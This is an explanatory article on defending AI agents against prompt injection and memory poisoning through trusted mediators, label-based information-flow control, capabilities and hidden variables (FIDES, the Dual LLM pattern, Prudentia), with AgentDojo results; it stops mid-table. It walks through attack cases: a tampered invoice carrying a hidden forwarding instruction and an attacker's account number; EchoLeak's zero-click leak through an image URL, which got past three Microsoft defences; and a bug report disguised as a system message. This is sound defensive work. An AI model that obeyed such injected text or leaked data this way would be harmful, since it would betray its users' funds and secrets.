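# Mediated interfaces between an AI model, its tools and its memory

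## Why an AI agent's data needs a controlled path

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and, in many products, keeps a memory between conversations. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox, open files or send a payment. An agent therefore reads text by many people, including people its user has never met, and then acts with its user's authority. A stranger whose text reaches the agent may be able to steer its next action or use it to leak a secret.

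A mediated interface puts trusted code, called a mediator, between the model and its tools or memory. The mediator is conventional software rather than another language model, and every read, write or tool call of a given kind has to go through it. It can withhold data from the model, give the model a handle (a name that stands for the data), or refuse a call. Researchers published several such designs in 2025 and 2026. Most of the parts are decades older and come from operating-system security, which also had to let untrusted programs do useful work on data that matters.

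### The loop and its single channel

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop over a growing list of messages. System messages hold the developer's instructions, user messages hold the task, assistant messages hold the model's output and tool messages hold the tools' results. At every turn, the application gives the model the whole list and descriptions of the available tools. The model then either answers the user, which ends the loop, or produces a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, appends the result to the list and queries the model again.

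To send an email or open a file, the model produces text that requests a call. The surrounding application decides whether to run the call, so a mediator can intervene between the request and the action. But before each query, the application joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of any emails the agent has read, including those from strangers, into a single string, which the model receives as one sequence of tokens. When the agent looks up a note from last week, the note's text is added to the same string.

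Markers inside the string show where each role begins, but the markers are tokens too. An attacker can write text that imitates a marker or the tone of a system message. The model runs the same learned computation over genuine and imitation text, and nothing in its input proves where a sentence came from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026), a position paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, bases its argument on this point.

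They compare the problem to SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that build a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the intended command and start their own. Filtering out suspicious words reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The lasting fix was the parameterized query, which sends the command and the visitor's values to the database separately, so that no value can become a command. A language model has no separate channel for data.

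Bhattarai and Vu state the comparison as a theorem. If a system decides what counts as an instruction using only the text's content and the model's own computation, then an attacker can write some text that the model has a non-zero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. The proof is only a sketch and follows almost directly from the definitions, since content can satisfy a rule based on content. A non-zero probability could also be as low as one in ten million, so the theorem does not show that training models to resist such text is pointless, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that training lowers attack rates. The theorem does support the narrower claim that a low failure rate on a fixed set of test attacks gives no bound on the failure rate against someone who keeps rewriting the attack until it works.

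Prompt injection is text placed in data the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the indirect form, which matters here, the attacker never talks to the agent, but puts the text in a web page, email or file that the agent later fetches for the user. The text can be invisible to people, such as white letters on a white page.

### An invoice on Monday, a payment on Tuesday

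*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a design from the University of South Florida, gives an example that shows most of the difficulties. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a supplier called Acme and keep its details for later. Suppose the invoice is for $4,200, the amount in a similar example in *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a design from TU Berlin. An attacker has tampered with the invoice, replacing the account number with their own and adding a hidden instruction, such as to forward the user's other invoices to an outside address. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice.

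The hidden instruction does damage only if a model reads and follows it, but the false account number can do damage even if the agent ignores every suspicious sentence in the document. Suppose the agent picks the payment tool, enters 4,200 dollars and copies the account number from the invoice. It has taken exactly the steps the user asked for, and the money goes to the attacker. A filter trained to spot malicious instructions would not flag the account number, because it is just a string of digits.

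Either of them can also be planted on Monday and take effect on Tuesday. This is memory poisoning, in which content planted in an agent's stored memory affects a later session. Girrens and Wang distinguish a delayed planning attack, in which the stored instruction enters the model's context the next day and changes what the agent decides to do, from a delayed execution attack, in which only the stored value comes back, as an argument to a payment. The delay is a problem because the text loses its context. On Monday it clearly came from an outside document, but on Tuesday it comes from the agent's own notes and, unless the note records its origin, looks the same as something the user dictated. The user's request is legitimate on both days, but Tuesday's refers to the planted content.

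There are four things to protect here, and it helps to keep them apart because a defence for one may do nothing for the others:

- The choice of actions. The hidden line must not be able to add a call that forwards invoices, or to remove or reorder the calls the user wanted.
- The arguments of actions. A payment to the wrong account is a failure even when paying was the right thing to do.
- Secrecy. Acme's prices, and whatever else the agent has read, must not reach people who have no right to see them.
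- Later sessions. Whatever limits applied to the invoice on Monday must still apply to the copy in memory on Tuesday.

If an agent fixes its whole plan before it opens the invoice, the hidden instruction can't change the sequence of calls, but the agent can still send 4,200 dollars to the attacker. A rule that private data may go only to authorized readers does not stop an injection from deleting files. Costa and colleagues say that their own secrecy rule does not prevent prompt injection by itself, though it limits what an injection can leak.

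### EchoLeak, a leak from a deployed assistant

Secrecy has failed in products that companies use every day. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft patched the flaw in May and the public report followed on 11 June. In Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the head of Aim Labs describes how the flaw worked.

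An attacker sends an employee an email, which the employee doesn't need to open. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot searches the mailbox, stored files and chat history for relevant passages to put in the model's context. The attacker has written the email to match many likely questions, so the search returns it along with the company's private documents. The email contains instructions, phrased as guidance for a human colleague, to put the most sensitive item available in a web address. The model then includes an image at that address in its answer. When the employee's browser requests the image to display the answer, the request sends the sensitive item to a server the attacker controls.

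The sink in this chain, meaning the point where data takes effect or leaves the system, was the user's own screen rather than a payment or an outgoing email. Ravia's team got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier meant to catch injected prompts, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that limited where images could come from. According to Ravia's description, all three worked on the form of the text or the destination's domain, and none tracked that a stranger's email had been combined with private files to produce the address.

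INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected no customers. He also calls it the first attack of its kind on a major AI product that needed no action by the victim. Aim develops guardrails against this class of attack, so it has an interest in presenting the attack as new. Willison's short comment on the disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), instead treats it as an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. He argues that any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out will have the same flaw. That seems right, and it suggests why patching one route out is not enough. A later Microsoft notice, *CVE-2026-42824*,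 reports another flaw through which an attacker could extract information from the same product, but gives too little detail to tell whether the mechanism was similar.

### Older rules for programs that nobody trusts

Military computing faced a related problem around 1970, when several users with different clearances shared one machine and nobody could check every program on it for hidden code. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, Anderson (1972) proposed the reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses every attempt by a program to reach data. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

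Those conditions apply to agents almost unchanged, and they are stricter than they look. A careful check on the email tool does little good if the agent can also send data through a command line with network access. A policy file that the agent can edit is not protected from tampering. A language model that screens another model's actions fails the condition about size, because nobody can examine its behaviour on all inputs. It also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker could manipulate it in the same way as the agent. For both reasons, the mediator has to be ordinary code.

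A reference monitor still needs a rule to apply. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied one for secrecy in 1973. A program may not read data above its clearance, and a program that can read secret data may not write to a less secret place. The restriction on writing guards against programs that may be working for somebody else. If the rule holds, a hostile program can read a secret file but cannot copy its contents anywhere less secret. In the mid-1970s Kenneth Biba reversed the scheme to protect integrity, the trustworthiness of data. Under his rule, a process that handles reliable records should not take in unreliable input, and unreliable sources should not write to reliable records. Bell and LaPadula's rule would stop Acme's prices from leaking, and Biba's would stop a doctored account number from reaching the payment system.

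Dorothy Denning gave such rules a common mathematical form in 1976. She required the security classes to form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least class at or above both. When a program combines data from two classes, the result belongs to that class. Whether data may flow to a place then depends only on the ordering, so the check is mechanical and doesn't require understanding what the data means.

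The term "capability" goes back to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, proves its holder may access the object it names. By contrast, anybody can type a file name, so the system then has to work out whether that person may use the file.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, of a program that overwrote a file its user could name but had no authority over. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept its Fortran compiler in a system directory and let it write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating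 system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file. The system had no way to express that the compiler was using its own permission on a file the user had chosen.

An agent is a deputy in this sense because it has access to the mailbox, which the hidden instruction in the invoice lacks. For the false account number, Hardy's reasoning suggests a payment tool that accepts only references to approved payees, not account numbers. The accounts department would issue these references, and an invoice could not forge them. This would work for known suppliers but not for a new one. Capabilities also overlap with Biba's concern more than their separate histories suggest. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally define freedom from such attacks and relate it to the integrity of information flow.

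### One label worked by hand

Agent designs that follow Denning attach a label to each piece of data. The label records who may read the data (confidentiality) and how far its source is trusted (integrity). The main rule is that derived data is as secret as its most secret input and as trusted as its least trusted input.

Take two documents, with reader sets from a worked example by Costa and colleagues. Users A, B and C may read the first, which comes from a trusted source. Users B, C and D may read the second, which came from outside and is untrusted. The agent writes a summary of both. For the readers, take the people on both lists:

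{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A cannot be allowed to read the summary because it may contain something from the second document, and D cannot because it may contain something from the first. For integrity, combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result, since a single sentence in the outside document may have shaped the whole summary. The full label is therefore "readable by B and C, untrusted".

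An email containing the summary passes the secrecy check if it goes to B and C, because both are in the summary's reader set. An email to A fails, even though A could read half of the source material. A payment tool that accepts only trusted input rejects the summary regardless of who makes the request. Combining the summary with other data can only make the resulting label more restrictive. If the summary becomes part of a report, no one other than B and C may read the report, even if its other sources are open to more people.

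The same way of combining labels applies to EchoLeak. Copilot's answer drew on an outsider's email and on files that only the employee and some colleagues could read, so its label would have been "readable by those people, untrusted". Whoever ran the server that received the image request could also read it, so a mediator with these labels would have refused to let the browser send it. This works only if someone treats the screen as a sink, an output where labels must be checked. In their basic set-up, Costa and colleagues assume that answers to the user are harmless and run their checks just before tool calls. That assumption fails when a browser fetches images by itself, but they add that a deployment can check answers as well where the assumption does not hold.

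Costa and colleagues cautiously give each model output the combined label of everything in the model's context, because nobody can reliably tell which input shaped which word. A single outside email therefore makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on a paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, reaches the same position without using a lattice of labels. He assumes that an attacker who gets text into the context controls all of the model's output, including tool calls. This assumption is pessimistic, but a guarantee that has to hold against the best possible attack requires it.

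If applied strictly, the rule blocks the payment. Every invoice comes from outside, so an agent that has read one may not pay it, and an accounts department would soon switch the rule off. Two kinds of deliberate exception make the rule workable. Declassification releases secret data to readers its label would exclude. Ma and Schmid's system, for example, withholds the invoice from the model but gives the model a short summary with the vendor, the amount and the due date. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted after a decision that justifies doing so. For example, a clerk might compare the account number on Acme's invoice with the one on file and approve it.

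The labels guarantee nothing about the exceptions, so an attacker will concentrate on them. The obvious way to endorse something is to ask the user, but this quickly becomes less effective. In 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as they could, and Costa and colleagues also list confirmation fatigue among the weaknesses of existing defences. A clerk may well catch an attacker's account number when checking one number a week, but probably not when approving two hundred agent requests a day.

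### Handles that an app cannot open

*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) describes a way for smart-home programs to work with data they are not allowed to read, and Ma and Schmid name this system as the model for their handles. Its main example is an app that unlocks the front door when it recognizes a face. The app needs the camera picture, and it also needs the internet to notify the owner. Permission systems of the time would have given the app both, and the owner had to trust that the pictures stayed at home.

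FlowFence requires the developer to split an app into quarantined modules, which are functions that process sensitive data in sandboxes, and ordinary code, which decides when each module runs but never accesses the data. In an app that unlocks a door by face recognition, the camera software publishes a picture with a taint label marking it as camera data. The app's ordinary code receives an opaque handle, a reference that only a sandbox can open, and passes it to the face-recognition module. FlowFence opens the handle inside the sandbox and adds the camera label to that sandbox, so the module's output comes back as a new handle with the same label. To unlock the door, the module must use a trusted interface that checks the data's source and sink against the app's declared policy. This policy allows camera data to flow to the door lock but not to the internet, so FlowFence blocks any attempt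 to send it there.

Besides the picture itself, the handles hide the data's type, size and label, and whether the module crashed. Ordinary code cannot read any of these details because hostile code could use them to leak information. For example, a module could crash on purpose whenever it recognized a certain person, and the code outside could contact a server only after a crash. The server's operator could then tell who was at the door without receiving the picture. This is an implicit flow, in which a program reveals information through the action it takes, rather than an explicit flow, in which it copies the data. FlowFence prevents this by hiding any detail that the outside code could branch on. Its threat model excludes timing and similar side channels.

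The system added moderate coding work and overhead. Three existing apps grew from an average of 232 lines of code to 332, and one developer new to the system needed five days to convert all three. Each sandbox used about 2.7 megabytes of memory, and recognizing a face and unlocking the door took 4.9 per cent longer.

The developer of a door-lock app knows in advance which modules to run and in what order, and can write that down without looking at a picture. An agent, however, gets a new task with every request and often has to look at the data to know what to do next. For example, it cannot pay "the invoice that is due this week" without finding out which invoice that is.

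### A model with tools and a model without

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, proposed dividing an assistant's input between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that its output may become malicious at any moment. The controller, which is regular software, mediates between the two models.

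Willison's example is a request to summarize the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. It then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can ruin the summary, but it never reaches a model that can take actions. Willison allows the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output in one case. If the output must be one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that it is and pass it on, because a word from a list the developer wrote can't contain a new instruction.

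He called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker can still use displayed text to persuade a person to copy data to a hostile website.

The invoice example shows a further gap in the pattern, which protects the choice of actions but not their arguments. Willison's post does not cover payments, but its rules are clear enough to apply to them. Suppose the user wants Acme's invoice fetched and paid at once. The controller stores the document as $VAR1, the quarantined model extracts the account number, and the controller stores that as $VAR2. The privileged model, which has seen neither, calls the payment tool with 4,200 dollars and $VAR2. The hidden instruction has failed, but the money still goes to the attacker because the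 extracted account number is the attacker's.

In April 2025 Willison added a note that a Google DeepMind system called CaMeL had addressed a flaw in his proposal. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and, according to Girrens and Wang, labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. A policy for the payment tool can then require the account number to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang also point out that this flexibility makes security depend on someone writing the right policy for every tool.

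Willison's post also limits its variables to a single task and has no rules for what happens once the agent saves one. If the controller writes the invoice's text to an ordinary notes file and the privileged model opens that file the next day, the hidden instruction has reached the one model that can act on it.

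## FIDES: untrusted tool results kept behind variables

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) is an agent design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft that builds on the labels described above. It borrows Willison's split between a model with tools and a model without. Its planner consists of the model that chooses the next tool call and the code around that model. Willison's controller hides everything that comes from outside, while FIDES hides a piece of data only if reading it would restrict what the planner may do afterwards.

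Both simpler options have serious drawbacks. An agent that reads a stranger's email directly can no longer make a payment, as described above. An agent that hides every tool result keeps untrusted text out of its context, but it has to plan without seeing the results, even when a result is only a list of the company's own meeting rooms.

### How a tool result becomes a variable

Tools usually return structured data, such as a list of emails, each with a sender, arrival time, subject and body. FIDES lets a developer label the whole result, one email or a single field, and a label on any part covers everything inside it. A mailbox tool could label the arrival time as trusted, because the mail server sets it, and the body as untrusted.

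FIDES also keeps one label for the planner's context, meaning everything in the message history. At the start this label is normally "trusted, public", since the design assumes that the developer's instructions and the user's request are both. Before a tool result enters the history, FIDES applies this rule to it:

```
hide(value, label):
    if combine(label, context_label) != context_label:
        x = new variable name
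        memory[x] = (value, label)
        return x
    if value is an object or a list:
        return value with hide applied to each part
    return value
```

FIDES first checks whether adding the data would change the context's label. If so, it stores the data in memory and adds only a name to the history. Otherwise, it looks inside the value, because a harmless list can contain a harmful field. The planner might then see an email's arrival time next to a name such as `#read_emails_0.body`, which identifies the tool and field the hidden text came from. The context's label stays the same because nothing restrictive has entered the history. If the context is already untrusted, FIDES shows further untrusted text openly, as long as that text is no more secret than the context.

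The planner can use a variable's name as an argument in a later tool call. FIDES substitutes the stored value just before the tool runs, and the value keeps its own label. A call therefore has one label for the decision to make it, taken from the planner's context, and a separate label for each argument.

### Two policies, checked before each call

Ordinary code checks these labels against a policy before it runs the tool. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

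- A consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, must rest on trusted data. The decision to make the call and all of its arguments must be trusted.
- For a call that sends data out, every reader of the channel must have permission to read what the call sends. The readers of an email are its recipients, and the readers of a group chat are its participants.

A developer can require either policy or both for a tool. If a tool has only the first policy, the agent can still send secret data to a new reader, but only when no untrusted text has influenced the call, so it is reasonable to treat the disclosure as intended by the user. Security researchers call this robust declassification. The second policy covers data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an observer might infer from which calls the agent makes.

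Because each argument has its own label, a developer can also write rules for individual arguments. Suppose a user asks the agent to search the web for a topic and message the findings to a colleague. The findings are untrusted, so a rule that all arguments must be trusted would block the message. But the user named the recipient and decided to send the message. A policy for `send_message` can require the recipient and the decision to send to be trusted, while accepting any text as the body. Someone who controls a web page the agent reads could then put false statements into the message, but could not redirect it or make the agent send one the user never requested.

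A planner without variables can't use this rule. It writes the recipient and the body together, from a context that contains the web page, so both get the label "untrusted".

### Answers of a fixed type

Some tasks only require passing variables along. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data is. "Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack" is data-independent because the agent can read the emails into a variable and pass it to the messaging tool. "Summarize my top three emails and send the summary" is too, although a quarantined model has to write the summary. A task is data-dependent if different data would require different actions, so the planner has to learn something about what the variables contain.

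FIDES gives the planner two tools for working with variables. `inspect` opens a variable in the planner's context, and the context then takes on the variable's label. `query_llm` sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. The planner specifies the answer's type in advance, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any token that would break a given format, restricts the quarantined model's answer to that type.

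The type then becomes part of the label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, with yes/no at the bottom, a choice from a list above it and free text at the top. A yes/no answer from a stranger's email has the label "untrusted, public, yes/no", and a policy can accept that label for a consequential call while rejecting "untrusted, public, free text". The attacker may control the answer, but a yes or no carries only one bit, and a choice among four options carries two. As with Willison's fixed categories, neither is large enough to hold an instruction, although many small answers together can carry more information.

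The paper's example is a request to read the top three emails, check them for a request to set up a meeting, and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES completes it in five calls:

1. `read_emails` fetches the emails, and FIDES stores them as `#read_emails_0`.
2. `query_llm` asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no, and FIDES stores it as `#query_llm_0`.
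3. `inspect` opens `#query_llm_0`, so the planner sees "yes".
4. `query_llm` asks for the event's details in the format that the calendar tool needs, and FIDES stores them as `#query_llm_1`.
5. `set_event` receives `#query_llm_1` and creates the event.

If the answer in the third call is "no", the planner stops. If it is "yes", the planner's context now contains one untrusted bit, and a strict version of the first policy would block the fifth call. Costa and colleagues relax the policy here because a yes or no on its own is unlikely to work as an injection. The policy for `set_event` must also accept untrusted arguments, since the date and participants come from the email. An attacker can therefore add a meeting of their choosing to the calendar, though they could probably have done that with an ordinary invitation. They still cannot use the email's text to instruct the planner to delete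 other events or forward the mailbox.

### The invoice under these rules

Costa and colleagues do not discuss an invoice like Acme's, but their rules are definite enough to apply to one. Suppose first that the user asks the agent to fetch the invoice and pay it at once. As in Willison's pattern, the planner never reads the hidden instruction, and the payment tool receives the account number and the amount from variables.

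Under the first policy, the mediator refuses the payment because both arguments are untrusted. This stops the attacker but would also block payment of an honest invoice. A rule for individual arguments could require a trusted account number, which the user would type in or the agent would fetch from the company's own supplier records. The amount is a smaller risk, but if it comes from the invoice, an attacker who can't redirect the money can still inflate the bill.

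Limiting the type of the answer does little to stop an attacker from substituting an account number. The limit works against instructions because they need space, but the attacker's account number is as long as Acme's. It would be safer for the payment tool to accept only approved payees, as Hardy's reasoning suggested, and for the quarantined model to pick a name from that list. At worst, the attacker could then send the money to another approved supplier.

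For the benchmark, Costa and colleagues loosened the first policy so that it checks only whether the decision to call a tool was trusted, not whether the arguments were, and they applied this looser policy to `send_money`. The decision to pay came from the user, so the policy would allow the call with the false account number, and the money would go to the attacker.

In the formal model, anything a tool writes to storage gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and whatever the tool read. The note that the agent saves on Monday would therefore be untrusted, and FIDES would hide it behind a variable on Tuesday, but only if the system had kept the label with the note. In the tested implementation, small wrappers around the tools assign labels when data is read. If a developer wrote a wrapper that marked the agent's own notes as trusted, the hidden instruction would reach the planner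 on Tuesday.

### What the AgentDojo test measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service, Slack, and an office workspace with email and a calendar. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which set the attacker's goals. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The injected text was written with knowledge of the agent's tools and requested particular calls. They used GPT-4o and o1, both long since superseded, and averaged the results over five runs.

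AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear, but a company could not be sure that its own labels did. The researchers also left out constrained decoding because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so the results are not evidence about the type-limited answers described above.

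With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner that reads everything and has no policy checks. FIDES without policy checks allowed 21, about the same as the 20 for Tool Filter, a defence in which, before starting, the model discards the tools it doesn't expect to need. FIDES with policy checks allowed none.

The basic planner with policy checks also allowed no injections, so FIDES does not need its variables for security. Without the checks, the planner can open an untrusted variable and act on its contents, which is how the 21 injections succeeded. The variables let the agent still finish its work when the checks are on.

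The zeros depend on a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 3 successful injections for FIDES with checks and 20 for the basic planner with checks. In some of these cases the mediator had blocked the call, but the benchmark counted the attempt. In others the policies allowed the action, such as creating a calendar entry with no participants. Others changed only the agent's answer, for example by making it praise a place the attacker had named. Costa and colleagues exclude those because no tool call changed and no secret leaked. That is fair given the guarantees FIDES is designed to provide, but the altered answer may still mislead a user who relies on it to book a trip.

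The design more or less guarantees security if the labels and policies are correct. It was harder to predict how much useful work the agent could still do. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Model | Setting | Basic, no checks | Basic, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
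| GPT-4o | Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| o1 | Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| o1 | Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 78.8 | 56.2 |
| o1 | Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 79.0 | 54.3 |
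| o1 | Average | 84.0 | 44.4 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

With checks on for both, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 more with o1. The basic planner did better on travel tasks, completing 73 per cent with GPT-4o, compared with 41 per cent for FIDES. Many of these tasks use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted context, as long as no secret leaks, and none did. The basic planner could therefore read hotel reviews and continue, while FIDES also had to handle variables, which GPT-4o did badly. With o1, the gap shrank to 7 points.

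Hiding and revealing data lowered utility by 6.3 percentage points with o1 and 23.7 with GPT-4o, measured as the gap between the basic planner and FIDES with its policy checks switched off. Costa and colleagues give the smaller figure in their introduction and the larger one in their evaluation. Neither includes the effect of the policy checks, which anyone using FIDES for protection would leave on. With the checks on, FIDES scored 34 points below the unprotected basic planner with GPT-4o and 23 points below it with o1.

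A better model would recover only part of that loss. The FIDES paper classifies 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks as data-dependent, against 5 per cent in the workspace and 10 per cent in travel. According to the paper, an ideal model should complete all the data-independent tasks under these policies, or about 56 per cent in banking and 57 per cent in Slack. o1 nearly reached both figures. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which a rule against injections can hardly allow. In the workspace and travel tasks, o1 was still well short of the ideal, so a model that used variables more skilfully could improve a good deal there.

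Some of the successes were also luck. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines, but the planner saw a large amount, treated it as suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as correct, and the change broke no policy because the planner had read only trusted fields.

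### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Developers can now use FIDES in Agent Framework, a Microsoft toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's 20 May announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes FIDES as an experimental feature in version 1.3.0 and later. It is off until a developer adds it to an agent, and according to Microsoft's documentation it works only in Python so far.

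The announcement's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, the code-sharing site. A stranger files a report that ends with a paragraph disguised as a system message, telling the agent to read a file of passwords and keys and post the contents as a public comment. The developer has turned hiding off, so the model reads this paragraph and may obey it. The agent can read the file, but the file's contents are labeled "private", and the agent's context gets the same label once the agent reads them. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment.

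Once a developer adds the feature, the documented defaults are fairly strict. The framework hides untrusted results behind variables, blocks any call that breaks a tool's policy and logs the calls it blocks. The developer can have it ask the user for approval instead of blocking.

Microsoft's announcement and documentation give different defaults for the output of unlabelled tools. In the announcement, the output is trusted and public. In the documentation, it is untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as failing closed. That is true for integrity but not for secrecy, because "public" is the least restrictive secrecy label. If a developer forgets to label a mailbox tool, the agent can post the user's private emails through a tool that accepts only public data.

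Tools that take actions need settings as well. A developer can declare that a tool must not run in untrusted contexts, or set the highest level of secrecy it accepts. In the GitHub example, the file-reading tool has neither setting, and it runs after the agent has read the hostile report. The documentation also has a list of tools that may run in an untrusted context, which suggests that other tools may not, yet the file-reading tool runs without being on that list. It is therefore safer to declare explicitly that a payment tool must not run in untrusted contexts.

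The product is also coarser than the research design. It has three levels of secrecy (public, private and user identity) instead of lists of readers, so it can't express "readable by B and C". Its documented settings apply to a whole tool, and the framework checks them against the label of the whole context. None of these settings is equivalent to the rule that combined a trusted recipient with an untrusted message body. The relaxed policy in the meeting example has no equivalent either, because answers from the quarantined model are always untrusted, whatever their type.

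Microsoft lists the spread of labels through a whole run as a limitation. Development has continued since May, and version 1.26.0 in November added another optional setting, still marked experimental, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

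### Planning so that the user has less to approve

If the system asks the user about a blocked call, security takes up the user's time as well as causing some tasks to fail. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a February 2026 paper from largely the same Microsoft group, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like FIDES, because real products already ask for approval before consequential actions. GitHub Copilot's chat assistant, for instance, runs read-only tools by itself and asks the user about the rest. The completion rate of an unprotected agent is therefore calculated as if somebody were there to approve every such step, while the rate for FIDES with checks is calculated as if nobody were.

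They use two measures. For each run, let v be the number of tool calls that fail the policy check and so need a person. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v over all tasks that the agent completed. The task completion rate with at most k interventions is

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes two without help and one after two approvals, and it fails the fourth. Its TCR@0 is 50 per cent, its TCR@2 is 75 per cent and its load is 2. TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate with unlimited help.

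No people took part in the experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve them in harmless runs and refuse them in attacks. The measures therefore show how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would decide. The load also leaves out failed tasks, so an agent that fails the difficult ones can appear to need few approvals. TCR@k avoids this problem because it divides by all tasks.

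Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES without changing the enforcement code. The model's instructions now state which tools need a trusted context and how opening a variable affects the context. Costa and colleagues had already suggested that a planner with this information would find better plans. Before opening a variable, Prudentia must also call a planning tool, explain why it can't avoid opening it, and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

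The third change lets the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving individual calls. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks, each needing a tool that requires a trusted context. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email, its label changes to "trusted" and the agent does all ten tasks without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues instruct the model to ask for endorsement when it expects to make more than one such call. They left out a similar option for declassification because whether someone may share private data depends too much on the recipient and occasion.

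Endorsement reduces interruptions but makes more depend on one decision. If a clerk endorses Acme's tampered invoice after a quick look, the white text on the white page becomes trusted too, and the agent may pay the false account and forward the other invoices without asking again. A clerk who approves only the payment sees one account number and can compare it with the one on file. For an invoice, approving the call seems clearly safer, and Prudentia's instructions would lead to that choice when only a single payment follows.

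Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo five times with each of four models. The results for the oldest and newest models are below. "Basic with checks" is the basic planner with labels and policies but no variables. The load is the total across all completed tasks.

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 (%) | TCR@∞ (%) | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 28.0 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Basic with checks | 38.4 | 72.2 | 39.4 |
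| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5 | 61.4 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic with checks | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
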